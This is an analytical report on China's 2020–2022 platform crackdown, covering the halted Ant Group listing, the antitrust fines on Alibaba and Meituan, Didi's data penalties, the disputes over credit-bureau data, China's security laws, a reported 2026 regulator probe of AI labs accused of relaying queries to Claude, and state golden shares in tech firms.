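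Ma disappeared from public view after the speech. Samvada World's *Jack Ma's speech that cost him his business* reports that he missed a chamber of commerce meeting he had addressed every year since 2016, and that a television show for entrepreneurs removed him from its website and promotional videos. The article also mentions his silence on Twitter, but that began on 12 October, before the speech, so it is poor evidence of punishment. He next appeared in January 2021, in a video for rural teachers. It is unknown whether officials told him to stay quiet or he decided to himself. In December 2024, *Jack Ma pushes AI drive in rare speech since Ant crackdown* (Chen, 2024) still treated a public talk by Ma as unusual.

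Ma did not lose control of Ant until January 2023. He was entitled to no more than 8.8% of Ant's shares after the listing, according to EqualOcean, but he had far more of the votes because entities he controlled voted shares belonging to others. When Ant rearranged those voting rights, his share of the votes reportedly fell from over 50% to about 6%, though he kept his economic stake.

In July 2023, two years after a separate antitrust fine on Alibaba, the authorities fined Ant about 7.1 billion yuan (nearly US$1 billion), or about 3% of what the share sale would have raised. The halted listing cost Ant far more than the fine. The authorities had halted it within a day, and the restructuring took more than two and a half years.

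Ant remained a large company after all this. It spent 35 billion yuan on AI research and development in 2025, and its payments and finance businesses still fund this spending, according to the business writer Shi.

### Risk, defiance or hidden shareholders

Regulators were worried about financial risk before the speech. In September 2020 the banking regulator imposed the borrowing limits that reappeared in the November draft. Later that month a deputy governor of the central bank criticised internet firms for mixing payments with credit, as *七“严”绝“剧*, a commentary by Chinese lawyers (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), pointed out. Lufax, another online lender, told investors in October that regulators wanted the big platforms to supply 20% to 30% of joint loans. Two people told Reuters that Ant, too, knew the details of the draft weeks in advance, but Ant denied this.

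Yet Ant had disclosed the scale of its lending in filings since late August, two months before the halt, and regulators had still approved the listing. If new facts about its loans had alarmed them, they could have delayed the sale for a few weeks and made Ant warn investors about the coming rules. Concern about risk explains the tighter rules much better than it explains a halt two days before trading.

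The speech fits the timing better. Half of the people Zhai and colleagues interviewed called it the trigger for a major escalation. The report on public reaction also suggests that officials cared about the insult itself, because they would have had little use for such a report if they cared only about bad loans. But the listing date also set a deadline, since anyone in government with an objection to Ant, for whatever reason, had to raise it before 5 November.

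Jack Ma's speech may have been a response to the coming rules rather than their cause. *Jack Ma's stalled IPO is about more than Beijing saving face* (Chandler and McGregor, 2020) cites the technology analyst Rui Ma, who argued that Jack Ma was too well connected not to know that stricter rules were coming. She wondered whether the speech was a desperate attempt to sway public opinion against them. If so, it only hastened a clash that was already coming.

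The third explanation appeared in February 2021, in a Wall Street Journal investigation that Kanebridge News republished. More than a dozen officials and government advisers said that Beijing had grown uneasy about who stood to profit from the sale. One investor was Boyu Capital, a private-equity firm co-founded by a grandson of the former leader Jiang Zemin, many of whose allies Xi had purged. Boyu's Shanghai subsidiary had invested in a second firm, which invested in a third, which held nearly 1% of Ant. At the planned valuation of more than US$300 billion, that stake was worth up to US$3 billion. Ant named the third firm in its prospectus but not Boyu. Another stake belonged to investors led by Li Botan, whose father-in-law, Jia Qinglin, once sat on the Politburo Standing Committee.

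According to the same officials, the investigation into these shareholders began before Ma spoke, which would help explain why Xi took an interest in a matter otherwise left to regulators. Ant replied that it had fully disclosed its shareholding structure in the prospectus and in public records. Boyu's role was not secret either. Euromoney's *Spinning Ant's IPO* noted that it played a key part in Ant's 2018 fundraising, and Global Voices' *Beijing's misgivings with tech billionaire Jack Ma* (2020) described a chart of its stake that circulated online in November 2020. Xi could have learned of Boyu's involvement years earlier. The officials who described the investigation were also anonymous, and some may have preferred to attribute the halt to concern about corrupt elites rather than to Xi's anger.

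These explanations can all be partly true, and the Journal's sources said that the speech and the ownership investigation together led to Xi's decision. On current evidence, financial risk is the best-documented reason for the new rules, and the speech is the most likely reason for the sudden halt. The hidden-shareholder explanation is weaker because it relies heavily on one newspaper's unnamed sources.

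### Evidence that would settle the question

Dated government documents would help most in establishing why the sale was halted. If officials had already proposed stopping it before Ma's speech on 24 October, the speech cannot have been the original cause, and the reasons given in the proposal would show whether they were worried about Ant's loans or its shareholders. If the first proposal came after the speech and focused on what Ma said, punishment would look much more likely. The obvious documents to check are Liu He's written instructions and the State Council's report to Xi, but neither is public.

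JD Digits, the finance arm of the retailer JD.com, was also preparing to list and funded only about 4% of the credit on one of its main products, according to Caixin Global's *JD.com's Fintech Unit May Stumble Before IPO* (2020). Its founder had made no speech like Ma's, but JD Digits still withdrew its application in 2021. This suggests that Ant's lending model would have run into trouble even if Ma had stayed silent. By then, however, officials were restraining the whole internet industry, so the comparison cannot show how they would have treated Ant otherwise.

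If officials had forced the politically connected investors, Boyu and Jia's son-in-law, to sell while leaving other early backers alone, the shareholder explanation would be much stronger. Ma's loss of votes is weaker evidence, because a government might remove a dominant founder to punish him, to improve the governance of a risky lender, or to make the lender's ownership easier to see.

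## The 2020–2022 platform crackdown and its costs

The campaign began with the halting of Ant's share sale, lasted until spring 2022 and reached most of China's large internet companies. Regulators fined Alibaba and the food-delivery company Meituan for anticompetitive conduct, ended for-profit tutoring in school subjects and cut children's online gaming to about three hours a week. Investors lost far more than regulators collected in fines. Project Syndicate's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* put the fall in the firms' market value at more than US$1 trillion. Antitrust fines on platforms totaled a little over 22 billion yuan (about US$3.4 billion) by the end of 2024, according to ProMarket.

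### From a Politburo phrase to a campaign

On 10 November 2020, a week after the suspension of Ant's IPO, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces competition law, published draft antitrust rules for online platforms. China's largest technology firms lost US$260 billion of market value in two days, according to *Beijing's new antitrust rules have cost Chinese tech giants $260 billion* (McGregor, 2020).

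The Politburo supplied the slogan a month later. On 11 December it promised to strengthen anti-monopoly work and prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital", as state television reported in CGTN's *China vows to strengthen anti-monopoly efforts in 2021* (2020). It had never singled out the expansion of capital before, according to the South China Morning Post's *China targets monopolies in warning to keep big capital in check*. The phrase named no company and no offence, so every agency could look for disorderly capital in its own field. Several did:

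- 24 December 2020: SAMR announced an investigation of Alibaba. Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and the retailer JD.com lost nearly US$200 billion in two trading sessions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Alibaba antitrust probe causes concern on what's next for Chinese tech* (2020).
- 7 February 2021: the platform rules took effect. They restrict exclusive dealing, discriminatory pricing, acquisitions and the favouring of a platform's own products.
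- 10 April: SAMR fined Alibaba. Three days later it and other agencies called in 34 internet companies, including Tencent and Baidu, and told them to correct their own violations within a month, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.
- 24 July: three weeks after the CAC opened its case against Didi, the Party and the State Council published the tutoring rules.
- 30 August: the publishing regulator announced the gaming limits.
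- 8 October: SAMR fined Meituan.

No other measure in the crackdown damaged a single industry as much as the tutoring rules. Alibaba could pay its fine and go on selling, but the tutoring companies lost the right to profit from their main business. Those that taught subjects from the nine years of compulsory schooling had to become non-profit organisations, and could no longer raise money on the stock market or teach those subjects at weekends or in school holidays. Officials said they wanted to relieve overworked pupils and reduce what families spent. Shares in New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, fell more than 47% when the rules came out (Li, 2022). Its founder later said that the company had dismissed 60,000 people in 2021.

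The gaming limits allowed under-18s to play online only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. They cost the industry little directly. Tencent said that players under 16 brought in 2.6% of its game receipts in China. The regulator that set the limits probably did more harm by approving no new games between late July 2021 and April 2022, because companies need its approval to charge players.

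By March 2022 the economy was slowing, and an index of US-listed Chinese internet firms had fallen 52.2% in thirteen months, according to Zhao's *Regulating big tech in China*. On 16 March, officials at a meeting chaired by Vice Premier Liu He promised to finish "rectifying" the large platforms soon and told agencies to consult financial regulators before announcing policies that could move markets. Game approvals resumed in April.

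### The cases against Alibaba and Meituan

From 2015, Alibaba barred merchants on its sites from opening shops on competing platforms or joining those platforms' promotions, a policy known as "choose one of two", as the law firm CMS explained in *SAMR Imposed Record Fine on Alibaba for Abuse of Dominant Position* (2021). Merchants who disobeyed could lose their place in Alibaba's own promotions or be ranked lower in its search results. SAMR, China's market regulator, found that Alibaba had more than half of the country's market for online retail platforms, enough for the law to presume dominance. It also pointed to Alibaba's payment, delivery and cloud businesses, and to the 98% of customers who still used its sites a year later.

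Besides the fine, Alibaba had to file a compliance report every year for three years. It accepted the penalty "with sincerity" the same day, according to Caixin (2021). Chinese companies can challenge such decisions in court, but few do, as the legal scholar Angela Zhang observes in *Agility Over Stability* (2021).

Meituan had demanded exclusivity from restaurants. SAMR fined it 3.44 billion yuan, or 3% of its 2020 domestic sales, and ordered it to return 1.29 billion yuan of deposits taken under the exclusive agreements, as Caixin's *Takeout Giant Meituan Fined $533 Million for Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2021) reported. Meituan also had to improve how it charged commission and protect its delivery drivers' rights.

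These two fines make up nearly all of the 22 billion yuan. Mergers that companies had failed to report accounted for 102 of SAMR's 107 platform decisions by the end of 2024. Officials had long tolerated these failures to report. Angela Zhang told Project Syndicate that officials avoided reviewing deals by companies with VIE structures because the legal status of those structures was uncertain.

### The fine against the fall in market value

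SAMR set Alibaba's fine at 4% of its 2019 domestic sales of 455.71 billion yuan, a base reported by Huo and Liu (2021), in *Alibaba Group fined $2.78 billion for abusing dominant market position*. The law allows anything from 1% to 10%. Khoo, Lai and Tian (2025), in *The Alibaba Antitrust Saga*, estimated that the fine equalled 4.2% of the value Alibaba lost in the days around the two announcements, or 1.8% of its loss over the whole investigation. Dividing the fine by those percentages gives the last two rows:

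| | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Lowest possible fine (1%) | US$0.7 billion (4.6 billion yuan) |
| Actual fine (4%) | US$2.8 billion (18.2 billion yuan) |
| Highest possible fine (10%) | US$7 billion (45.6 billion yuan) |
| Lost market value, days around the announcements | US$66 billion |
| Lost market value, whole investigation | US$154 billion |

The loss in market value was therefore at least twenty times the fine, and the highest possible fine would have been about a tenth of the smaller estimate of the loss. Khoo and colleagues note that fines made up 16% of the loss in comparable European cases and 13% in American ones.

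These estimates come from event studies, which compare a share's return with what the market's movement would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If the market falls 2% and a share that normally moves in step with it falls 15%, the abnormal return is −13%. The method works best over a few days. Over nearly four months, it also captures the effects of other news, such as the restructuring of Ant, in which Alibaba owned about a third, so it can overstate the campaign's effect. It can also understate that effect because it leaves out any loss the campaign caused across the whole market.

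The announcement of the investigation cut Alibaba's value by between 8% and 18%, depending on the exchange and the period measured. When SAMR announced the record fine, the shares rose by as much as 9%. Khoo and colleagues think that investors had feared something much worse, because Chinese law offers little guidance on how regulators will calculate a penalty. Uncertainty thus hurt Alibaba more than the fine did, and SAMR could create it without proving anything. But SAMR could not confine the effect to Alibaba.

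### Rivals, investors and new firms

Studies disagree about whether Alibaba's competitors gained. Huang, Yin and colleagues, in *Impact of Antitrust Events on Firm Market Value*, used daily share prices from 2010 to 2022 and found that the start of a Chinese investigation lowered the target's value and raised its competitors'. Zhao, who worked on that study, named JD.com and Pinduoduo among the gainers from the Alibaba case. Khoo and colleagues found that some competitors gained and others showed no significant change. But by their longer measure, which covered the whole investigation, JD.com lost 17% to 20%, close to Alibaba's 17% to 25%, even though it stood to gain most from the end of Alibaba's exclusive contracts. Investors seem to have first seen the case as good for Alibaba's competitors and then worried about which company would be targeted next.

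Antitrust cases against American platforms had much smaller effects. Huang and colleagues found only minor effects in the United States and Europe, and Chou and Wang, in *The antitrust crackdown on big tech*, found no statistically significant ones. Zhao suggests that Western cases take longer and end less predictably, so investors learn little when one opens.

The US$1 trillion loss is a poor measure of what the crackdown cost, because Chinese firms listed in New York also faced an American law that could have delisted them. *Analysing the Impact of China's Crackdown on Stock Market Performance* (2025) ran a regression on six technology firms' share prices and found a significant negative effect from November 2020 onwards. But the variable it used only marks the months after November 2020, so it cannot separate the crackdown's effect from that of other events in the same period. Between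 February and August 2021, an index of large US-listed Chinese firms fell 52%, while the main mainland index fell 18%, according to Fortune (2021).

The best evidence on start-ups comes from Rong, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*. They collected data on 19,196 new companies and 16,984 investments in the year before and the year after the platform rules took effect. They compared 41 industries where six big platforms had a strong presence with 127 where they did not. They subtracted the change in the second group from the change in the first to try to remove the effects of anything that affected both, such as the pandemic.

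After the rules were introduced, monthly investments in the exposed industries fell by 22.66% relative to the others, and the number of new firms fell by 17.37%, as Rong and colleagues reported in a later summary. Early funding fell most. If the platforms had been keeping newcomers out, the rules should have brought more of them in. Rong and colleagues attribute the declines to fear among investors, who could not tell which business models regulators would still allow once a start-up grew.

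This is good evidence that the campaign discouraged new firms, but weaker evidence about antitrust policy alone. Education was one of the 41 exposed industries, and the tutoring rules came out midway through the second year. Some investors may also have moved money from exposed industries to the comparison group, which would make the gap look larger than the true loss.

Chinese start-ups as a whole raised a record US$131 billion in 2021, according to eMarketer, and venture investors put US$8.8 billion into Chinese chip companies, compared with US$1.3 billion for American ones. These totals are consistent with the findings of Rong and colleagues, who compared industries and left out those the state had consistently supported. Investment was falling in consumer apps and rising sharply in chips. Angela Zhang counts this shift as one of the campaign's few benefits, although American restrictions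 on technology exports gave investors a separate reason to back Chinese chips.

The effect on innovation is harder to judge, because investment and firm numbers measure it only indirectly. Rong and colleagues found that new firms in the exposed industries became less likely to resemble the big platforms. This may be because some founders had more original ideas, or because others dropped good ideas that could draw regulators' attention.

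### Why Chinese regulation swings

Angela Zhang's *High Wire* (2024) offers the most developed explanation of why the campaign started and ended so suddenly. Zhang compares Chinese regulation to acrobats forming a pyramid on a tightrope, with the top leaders above the regulators, the regulators above the companies, and consumers and small merchants at the bottom.

In the lax phase, leaders want growth and signal tolerance. Regulators go easy on companies, companies lobby to keep regulation light, and censorship muffles complaints from people who are being hurt, so leaders learn of problems late. When a problem becomes a crisis, they order action, and officials who had been afraid to regulate become afraid to look idle. Agencies compete for authority and tend to overreach, since no independent court will stop them. Investors then get scared, growth suffers, and the leaders ease off, which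 lets new problems build up. In her 2021 paper, Zhang likened this to "bang-bang control", the engineering term for a controller that can only switch fully on or fully off, such as a simple thermostat.

Her account fits the sixteen months from Ant's suspension to Liu He's meeting, including how agencies with little connection to one another acted within weeks. It is less useful for prediction. Yeo, in a review of *High Wire*, notes that it is still unclear what would bring a new crackdown, for instance on generative AI. Yan (2025), in another review of the book, objects to the word "regulation" and recalls police taking control of an internet company's office by unplugging its connection.

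The case of the travel company Trip.com offers mixed evidence on Zhang's claim that campaigns do not turn into routine supervision. In July 2026 SAMR fined Trip.com 3.5 billion yuan for forcing hotels into exclusive deals and lowest-price guarantees, and confiscated another 1.7 billion yuan of commission. The fine was 7.5% of the company's domestic sales, a higher rate than Alibaba's. Slaughter and May's *A Costly Trip* (2026) called the case SAMR's first significant action against a technology company since 2021. According to the law firm's Chinese version, most of the conduct went back to 2020, so Trip.com had carried on throughout the crackdown and for four years after it, which supports Zhang's claim. But provincial regulators had summoned Trip.com at least four times in late 2025, according to The Daily Star's *China wields a steadier blade over tech giants*, and Xinhua's *Antitrust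 penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026) presented the case as "regular antitrust oversight". Repeated warnings followed by a penalty look more like ordinary enforcement than Alibaba's treatment did.

### Late regulation, redistribution or rival power

The official explanation is that ordinary regulation came late. Han Wenxiu, a senior Party economic official, admitted in December 2020 that supervision had lagged behind the platforms and in places did not exist, as Lu and Zhou reported in the Chinese press. American and European regulators also pursue exclusive dealing, and in 2023 JD.com won 1 billion yuan from Alibaba in a lawsuit over the same conduct. Late regulation accounts well for the charges against Alibaba and Meituan, but it does not explain why SAMR left Alibaba alone for five years and then finished the case in under four months.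 Nor does competition law explain the limits on children's screen time.

Angela Zhang argues that many of the seemingly random policies after 2020 were motivated by a desire to reduce inequality. The tutoring rules and the order that Meituan protect its drivers fit this reading. So does Alibaba's promise in September 2021 to spend 100 billion yuan on "common prosperity", Xi's programme for narrowing the gap between rich and poor. That was more than five times the company's fine, and no law required it. But a government concerned only with inequality would have had little reason to care about the platforms' shareholdings in other companies.

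Those shareholdings are the best evidence that the Party also wanted to weaken a rival source of power. Tencent cut its stake in JD.com from 17% to 2.3% in December 2021, and ByteDance disbanded its strategic investment department a month later. The companies could have ended exclusive contracts without taking either step. No public order required these moves, so the companies may have acted as a precaution, but the moves reversed the kind of expansion that the Politburo had warned against. The economist Zhu Ning, whom Lu and Zhou also quoted, warned that expanding capital could change how the public saw monopolies through its influence over the media.

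The authorities did not break up any of the large platforms, however, and Zhang believes that the crackdown entrenched them. Officials may have cared less about the companies' size than about whether they could resist. In January 2023, as regulators signalled that the campaign was ending, a fund controlled by the CAC took a 1% stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary, according to Laura He in *China still wants to control Big Tech. It's just pulling different strings*. An investment manager told her that the retreat was "a concession to economic reality" and that the state had not given up its goal of control.

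## Didi, credit records and the duty to share data

Chinese regulators also fought technology firms over data, wanting them to keep sensitive records out of foreign hands and to share other records with state-backed companies. The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York in June 2021 although the CAC had suggested that it wait. It lost its place in China's app stores within four days and its New York listing within a year. Getting loan records from Ant and Tencent took much longer. In 2018 the central bank set up a company to collect such records, and six years later it was still deciding whether to license another company that would hold Ant's.

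### Didi's listing in New York

In the weeks before Didi's listing, CAC officials questioned the security of its network and worried about what its maps revealed, according to Fortune (2021). They advised the company to delay the listing until it had reviewed its own security. But nobody ordered it to stop, PYMNTS reported, and its investors were pressing for a payout. Didi began trading on 30 June and raised US$4.4 billion, the largest such sale by a Chinese company since Alibaba's in 2014. Regulators reportedly thought their warning was enough (Lemert and Runde, 2021, *After Didi Fiasco, China Imposes Cybersecurity Reviews on Foreign IPOs*).

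The CAC announced a cybersecurity review that Friday and suspended downloads of Didi's app on Sunday, Euronews (2021) reported. People who already had the app could keep using it, but Didi could not sign up new customers until January 2023. The company left the New York exchange in June 2022, after its share price collapsed. On 21 July the CAC fined it 8.026 billion yuan (US$1.2 billion) and fined its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and its president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. In a statement translated in Pekingnology's *Cyberspace regulator's Q&A on DiDi's $1.2b fine*, Didi said it "sincerely" accepted the decision and thanked the authorities for their guidance.

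### What the CAC published and what it withheld

The CAC counted 16 violations and grouped them under eight headings, which appear in English in Webster's *Translation* (2022):

- illegally collecting 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums;
- excessively collecting 8.3 billion records of clipboard contents and installed apps;
- excessively collecting passengers' details, including 107 million facial-recognition records, 153 million home and work addresses and 1.4 million family relationships;
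- excessively collecting 167 million precise locations, some of them while the app was running in the background;
- excessively collecting 142,900 records of drivers' education, and storing 57.8 million drivers' identity numbers unencrypted;
- analysing 54 billion records of where passengers intended to go, along with their home cities and trips away, without clearly telling them;
- repeatedly asking carpool passengers for irrelevant telephone permissions;
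- failing to explain 19 purposes for which it processed personal data.

These add up to the CAC's total of 64.7 billion records, more than four-fifths of which concern passengers' intended trips. A ride-hailing company has to process such information in some form, and Didi's offence was to analyse it without clearly telling passengers. The total is therefore a poor measure of how serious the violations were.

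None of the eight headings explains why the CAC acted two days after the listing. The regulator said it had also found data processing that "seriously" affected national security, and it accused Didi of feigning compliance and evading supervision, but it kept the details secret. Observers commonly infer that officials feared American authorities could use the listing to obtain Didi's maps and trip records. The earlier warnings about the maps are consistent with this, but no published evidence confirms it. The accusation of feigned compliance may mean officials regarded their advice to wait as an instruction.

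The fine was more than 4% of Didi's annual revenue, close to the 5% maximum under the Personal Information Protection Law, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022). The law took effect in November 2021, four months after the review began. The CAC justified applying it by its finding that Didi's violations had started in 2015 and were still going on.

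Officials also closed the gap that had let Didi list without formal clearance. Since February 2022, a platform that holds personal data on more than a million users has had to pass a security review before listing abroad.

### What a credit bureau needs

A credit bureau gathers records from many lenders and sells reports on borrowers. It needs names, identity numbers and phone numbers to match the records to the right person, along with that person's borrowing and repayment history. Suppose someone owes 10,000 yuan to each of five lenders. Each lender sees only its own loan, but a bureau with records from all five can report the full debt of 50,000. If two of them withhold their records, the bureau will report 30,000, and a sixth lender may lend too much.

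The central bank launched a credit bureau called Baihang in March 2018, partly to cover 460 million people without formal credit histories. A month earlier, it had withdrawn the permissions that let Tencent and Ant's Sesame Credit build their own scoring schemes. Instead, it gave them and six other financial technology companies 8% of Baihang each. An industry association took the other 36%.

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China* (2019) reproduces a September 2019 Financial Times report in which a Baihang employee said that only three of the eight shareholders had agreed to supply data. A former Tencent employee confirmed that Tencent and Alibaba were withholding loan records. More than 700 other institutions had connected to the database, but most were small online lenders. According to China Banking News, a Baihang executive responded that talks with the two companies were continuing,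 so they may not have refused outright. Still, a year and a half after its launch, Baihang lacked the two largest collections of records.

Ant had good commercial reasons not to share its data. It gave its partner banks limited information about borrowers and took an average of 30% to 40% of the interest on their loans, by analysts' estimates in Daily Sabah's *Beijing to push tech giants to share consumer credit data* (2021). A senior regulator complained that smaller banks relied heavily on Ant's data to judge borrowers. If a bank could buy comparable records from a credit bureau, it would need Ant mainly to find customers and could push for a lower fee.

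The Financial Times' Lex column, republished by the NZ Herald, warned that the more information Alibaba and Tencent handed over, the harder it would be for foreign investors to see them as independent businesses. It also warned that the United States might class them as security threats.

### From Baihang to Ant's own licensed bureau

Ant's bargaining position weakened after the authorities halted its share sale. In April 2021, as part of Ant's restructuring, the central bank ordered it to break its "monopoly on information". Ant and the regulators then argued over who would control a new licensed bureau, and in June they reached a compromise that gave state companies from Zhejiang, Ant's home province, a majority. Zhu (2021) reported that Ant and the state-owned Zhejiang Tourism Investment Group would each take 35%, with smaller stakes for other investors.

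A person close to Ant told the Financial Times, in another report republished by the NZ Herald, that the tourism group knew "nothing" about credit scoring. Ant's team would run the bureau for the time being. Regulators evidently valued the state partner for its votes. A former central bank official expected the arrangement to ensure that Ant "listens to the party" on critical decisions.

The plan also changed how Ant would lend. Ant had assessed borrowers inside Alipay and made credit decisions "within seconds". Under the plan, a loan request would go first to the bureau, which would hold the borrower's credit profile, and then to Ant's lending app. The central bank's credit-reporting rules, in force since January 2022, put similar pressure on the whole industry by requiring a licence for personal credit reporting and barring financial institutions from buying such services from unlicensed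 firms.

The new bureau, Qiantang Credit, applied for its licence in November 2021. The central bank's guidelines allowed 60 days for a decision, as the South China Morning Post's *Ant Group-backed credit scorer Qiantang closer to licence in China* pointed out. Approval came three years later, in November 2024, according to KPL's *China approves third firm on personal credit reporting* (2024).

Other firms kept resisting. The central bank told more than a dozen of them, including Tencent and Meituan, to share data ranging from shopping records to travel history with Baihang and a second bureau, Pudao, according to Central Banking's *PBoC pushes big techs to hand over user data, report says*. China Banking News reported that the firms objected because the data earned them money and a competitor, JD.com, owned a quarter of Pudao. Banks also kept buying data directly from the platforms because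 the bureaus charged more. In 2025 ByteDance and Meituan turned down stakes in a planned fourth bureau, in which state companies were to hold at least 70%. ByteDance feared the connection would worsen its problems in the United States, according to Caixin's *Shanghai SOE to Lead New Personal Credit Reporting Firm* (2025).

This long dispute suggests that Chinese firms do not hand over whatever an official requests, but it is weak evidence of how they would answer the police or an intelligence agency. The firms were bargaining over a commercial asset with a regulator willing to negotiate, and Ant gave way after it had lost its share sale and needed new licences.

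### What the security laws require

China's security laws give the police and intelligence agencies powers that the central bank lacked in its dispute with Ant and Tencent. The broadest duty is in the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Two other laws cover networks and data more specifically:

| Law | Article | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
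| National Intelligence Law | 7 | Every organisation and citizen must support and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and keep what they know of it secret |
| National Intelligence Law | 14 | Intelligence agencies may require "necessary" support, assistance and cooperation |
| Cybersecurity Law | 28 in the original 2017 numbering | Network operators must give technical support to police and state security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes |
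| Data Security Law | 35 | Organisations and individuals must cooperate when those agencies need data for the same purposes; the agencies must first go through "strict" approval procedures |
| Data Security Law | 36 | Nobody may give data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval |

A regulator's power to demand records during an investigation is well documented, since the CAC has described ordering Didi to submit evidence. No comparable public record shows an intelligence agency using Article 7 or 14 to obtain a technology firm's user data. But Article 7 also requires secrecy, so the lack of published orders is weak evidence that such requests are rare.

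The claim that Chinese intelligence can read any company's files on demand is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. The NCSC, a US counter-intelligence agency, warned that China's security laws give Beijing "expanded legal grounds" for access to data that American firms hold in China, and may compel those firms' Chinese employees to assist. The warning described what the laws permit but did not establish how often officials use them.

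Some lawyers argue that the laws have limits. Assistance must be "necessary" and lawful, another article of the intelligence law protects the rights of individuals and organisations, and Article 35 requires prior approval. In 2018 Huawei, the telecommunications equipment maker, gave American regulators a legal opinion that relied partly on such safeguards.

Critics reply that no independent body enforces these limits. Article 35 does not require a judge's approval, and Article 24 of the same law makes security-review decisions final. A firm could in principle sue over some other orders, but only in a court under Party oversight, and perhaps without being free to reveal the request. Vague secrecy rules make this harder. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) describes a newer category of "work secrets", information that falls short of a state secret but could do harm if it leaked.

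The critics have the better argument, although the claim that "no firm can contest these laws" is true only of some decisions. The formal penalty for refusing a data request under Article 35 is also small, at most 500,000 yuan for a company. Didi's experience suggests that firms would comply anyway because a regulator can stop a company from gaining customers long before it decides on a fine.

### Chatbot queries and the investigation of September 2026

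People type draft contracts, computer code and medical worries into chatbots. Companies that run chatbots in China are network operators, so they have a duty to give security agencies technical support. This duty matters less for people who run an open model on their own computers, since their queries need not reach the developer.

In September 2026 the CAC was reportedly worried about queries leaving China. On the 10th, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused seven Chinese companies of secretly relaying customers' requests to Claude and harvesting the answers. It counted roughly 190 million exchanges (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*). Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of them, Kimi's maker Moonshot AI for about 23 million, and DeepSeek for 12.1 million in 14 days. Internetua reported that Anthropic had found names,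 email addresses and company information from hundreds of users in the prompts.

Twelve days later, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that the CAC was investigating those two companies. The regulator summoned all seven companies but soon focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples Anthropic had published. According to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, officials visited their offices and questioned executives and staff, fearing that military, police and corporate data had reached an American company.

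The reported investigation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The later articles repeat The Information's account, which relies on unnamed sources, so they do not confirm it independently. By 22 September neither company had commented publicly and the CAC had not decided on a penalty. The underlying accusation comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it named.

Article 36 would not cover the alleged transfers, because Anthropic is neither a court nor a law-enforcement agency. The CAC would more likely rely on its rules for sending personal and "important" data abroad. If the reports are right, the CAC's choice of targets suggests it cared more about exposed secrets than about companies copying an American model, since Alibaba's alleged campaign was by far the largest.

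American law-enforcement and intelligence agencies had suggested on 8 September that Chinese companies might be copying American models with their government's knowledge. An investigation prompted by Anthropic's report is hard to reconcile with that suggestion, unless other parts of the government knew about the copying and the CAC did not.

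## Golden shares and state investment in AI developers

A state shareholder with a board seat can step in before a company acts, whereas regulators fined Didi a year after its share sale and closed Neihan Duanzi over jokes its users had already posted. State bodies have bought stakes of about 1% in subsidiaries of Weibo, ByteDance, Kuaishou, Alibaba and Tencent. The ByteDance stake came with a veto over who runs the company's censorship. State investors have also put nearly 30 billion yuan into DeepSeek, but almost all of that money came without voting rights.

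### From state newspapers to private apps

A golden share, which Chinese officials call a "special management share", is a small holding with special rights. The idea started with state-owned media companies. The government would sell more of their shares to outside investors but keep a special class with a controlling vote or a veto (Conventus Law, 2016). Xi Jinping encouraged such shares in 2013.

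In 2016 regulators planned for the state to buy shares in companies it had never owned. Under one plan, the government would grant news licences to internet portals in exchange for at least 1% of their shares and a board seat. Its representatives could block content but would stay out of other daily business, people familiar with the plan told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. A plan for video sites went further, with state-owned companies buying between 1% and 10% and overseeing operations as well as content, according to Ding's *Govt mulls new ways to oversee video websites* (2016) and Global Voices' *China Mandates State-Private Management Model to Censor the Internet* (2016). The Financial Times later reported, in an article republished by the NZ Herald, that the media regulator advised state investors in 2016 to demand at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content.

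Fox Business' *Beijing Pushes for a Direct Hand in China's Big Tech Firms* reported that some companies expected the plan to fail, partly because their shareholders might sue. The state began with two small firms, the news app Yidian Zixun and the military news site Tiexue. China Banking News' *Beijing Wants a Slice of China's Online Giants* reported that the state agreed to pay 7.2 million yuan for 1.5% of Tiexue and the right to appoint a director. Tiexue would also pay to have its content reviewed. In May 2017 the CAC ordered online news providers to adopt special management shares.

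### The known stakes

According to The Standard, the usual buyer is a small company belonging to the China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC and the finance ministry set up. It buys into a domestic subsidiary rather than the parent company, so the parent's foreign investors keep the same shares as before. ByteDance said its subsidiary held the licences for Douyin and Toutiao, so the state director sits on the board of the company that needs the regulator's permission to operate.

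The corporate-data firm Sayari traced five of these purchases in *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024). The table combines its findings with the press reports.

| Company and subsidiary | Date | Price for 1% | Known rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo: Beijing Weimeng Chuangke | Before 2023 | Not given by Sayari | Not given by Sayari |
| ByteDance: Beijing ByteDance Technology | April 2021 | 2 million yuan | One of three directors; veto over the editor-in-chief; control of the content safety committee |
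| Kuaishou: Beijing Kuaishou Technology | 2022 | Not reported | A new director with apparent links to the buyer, a Beijing broadcaster; Kuaishou denied that the buyer had a veto |
| Alibaba: Guangzhou Lujiao | 4 January 2023 | Not reported | A new director; other rights unknown |
| Tencent: Shenzhen Yayue | October 2023 | 600,000 yuan | Unknown |

The prices were not commercial. The 7.2 million yuan paid for 1.5% of Tiexue, a niche military website, valued it at 480 million yuan. The same calculation values ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary at 200 million yuan, less than half as much, and the Tencent subsidiary at 60 million. ByteDance and Tencent evidently did not sell these shares to raise money.

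Chinese corporate records do not label golden shares, so Sayari looked for clues such as a 1% stake, a state owner further up the chain and a new director with no earlier ties to the company. Alibaba's new director, Zhou Mo, has the same name as a mid-level CAC official, which suggests that the director may be linked to the CAC. Two people involved also told the Financial Times that the CAC wanted tighter control over content on Alibaba's video site Youku and its browser UCWeb. But a director's name does not show what the director may veto, and the state may hold other stakes that nobody has noticed.

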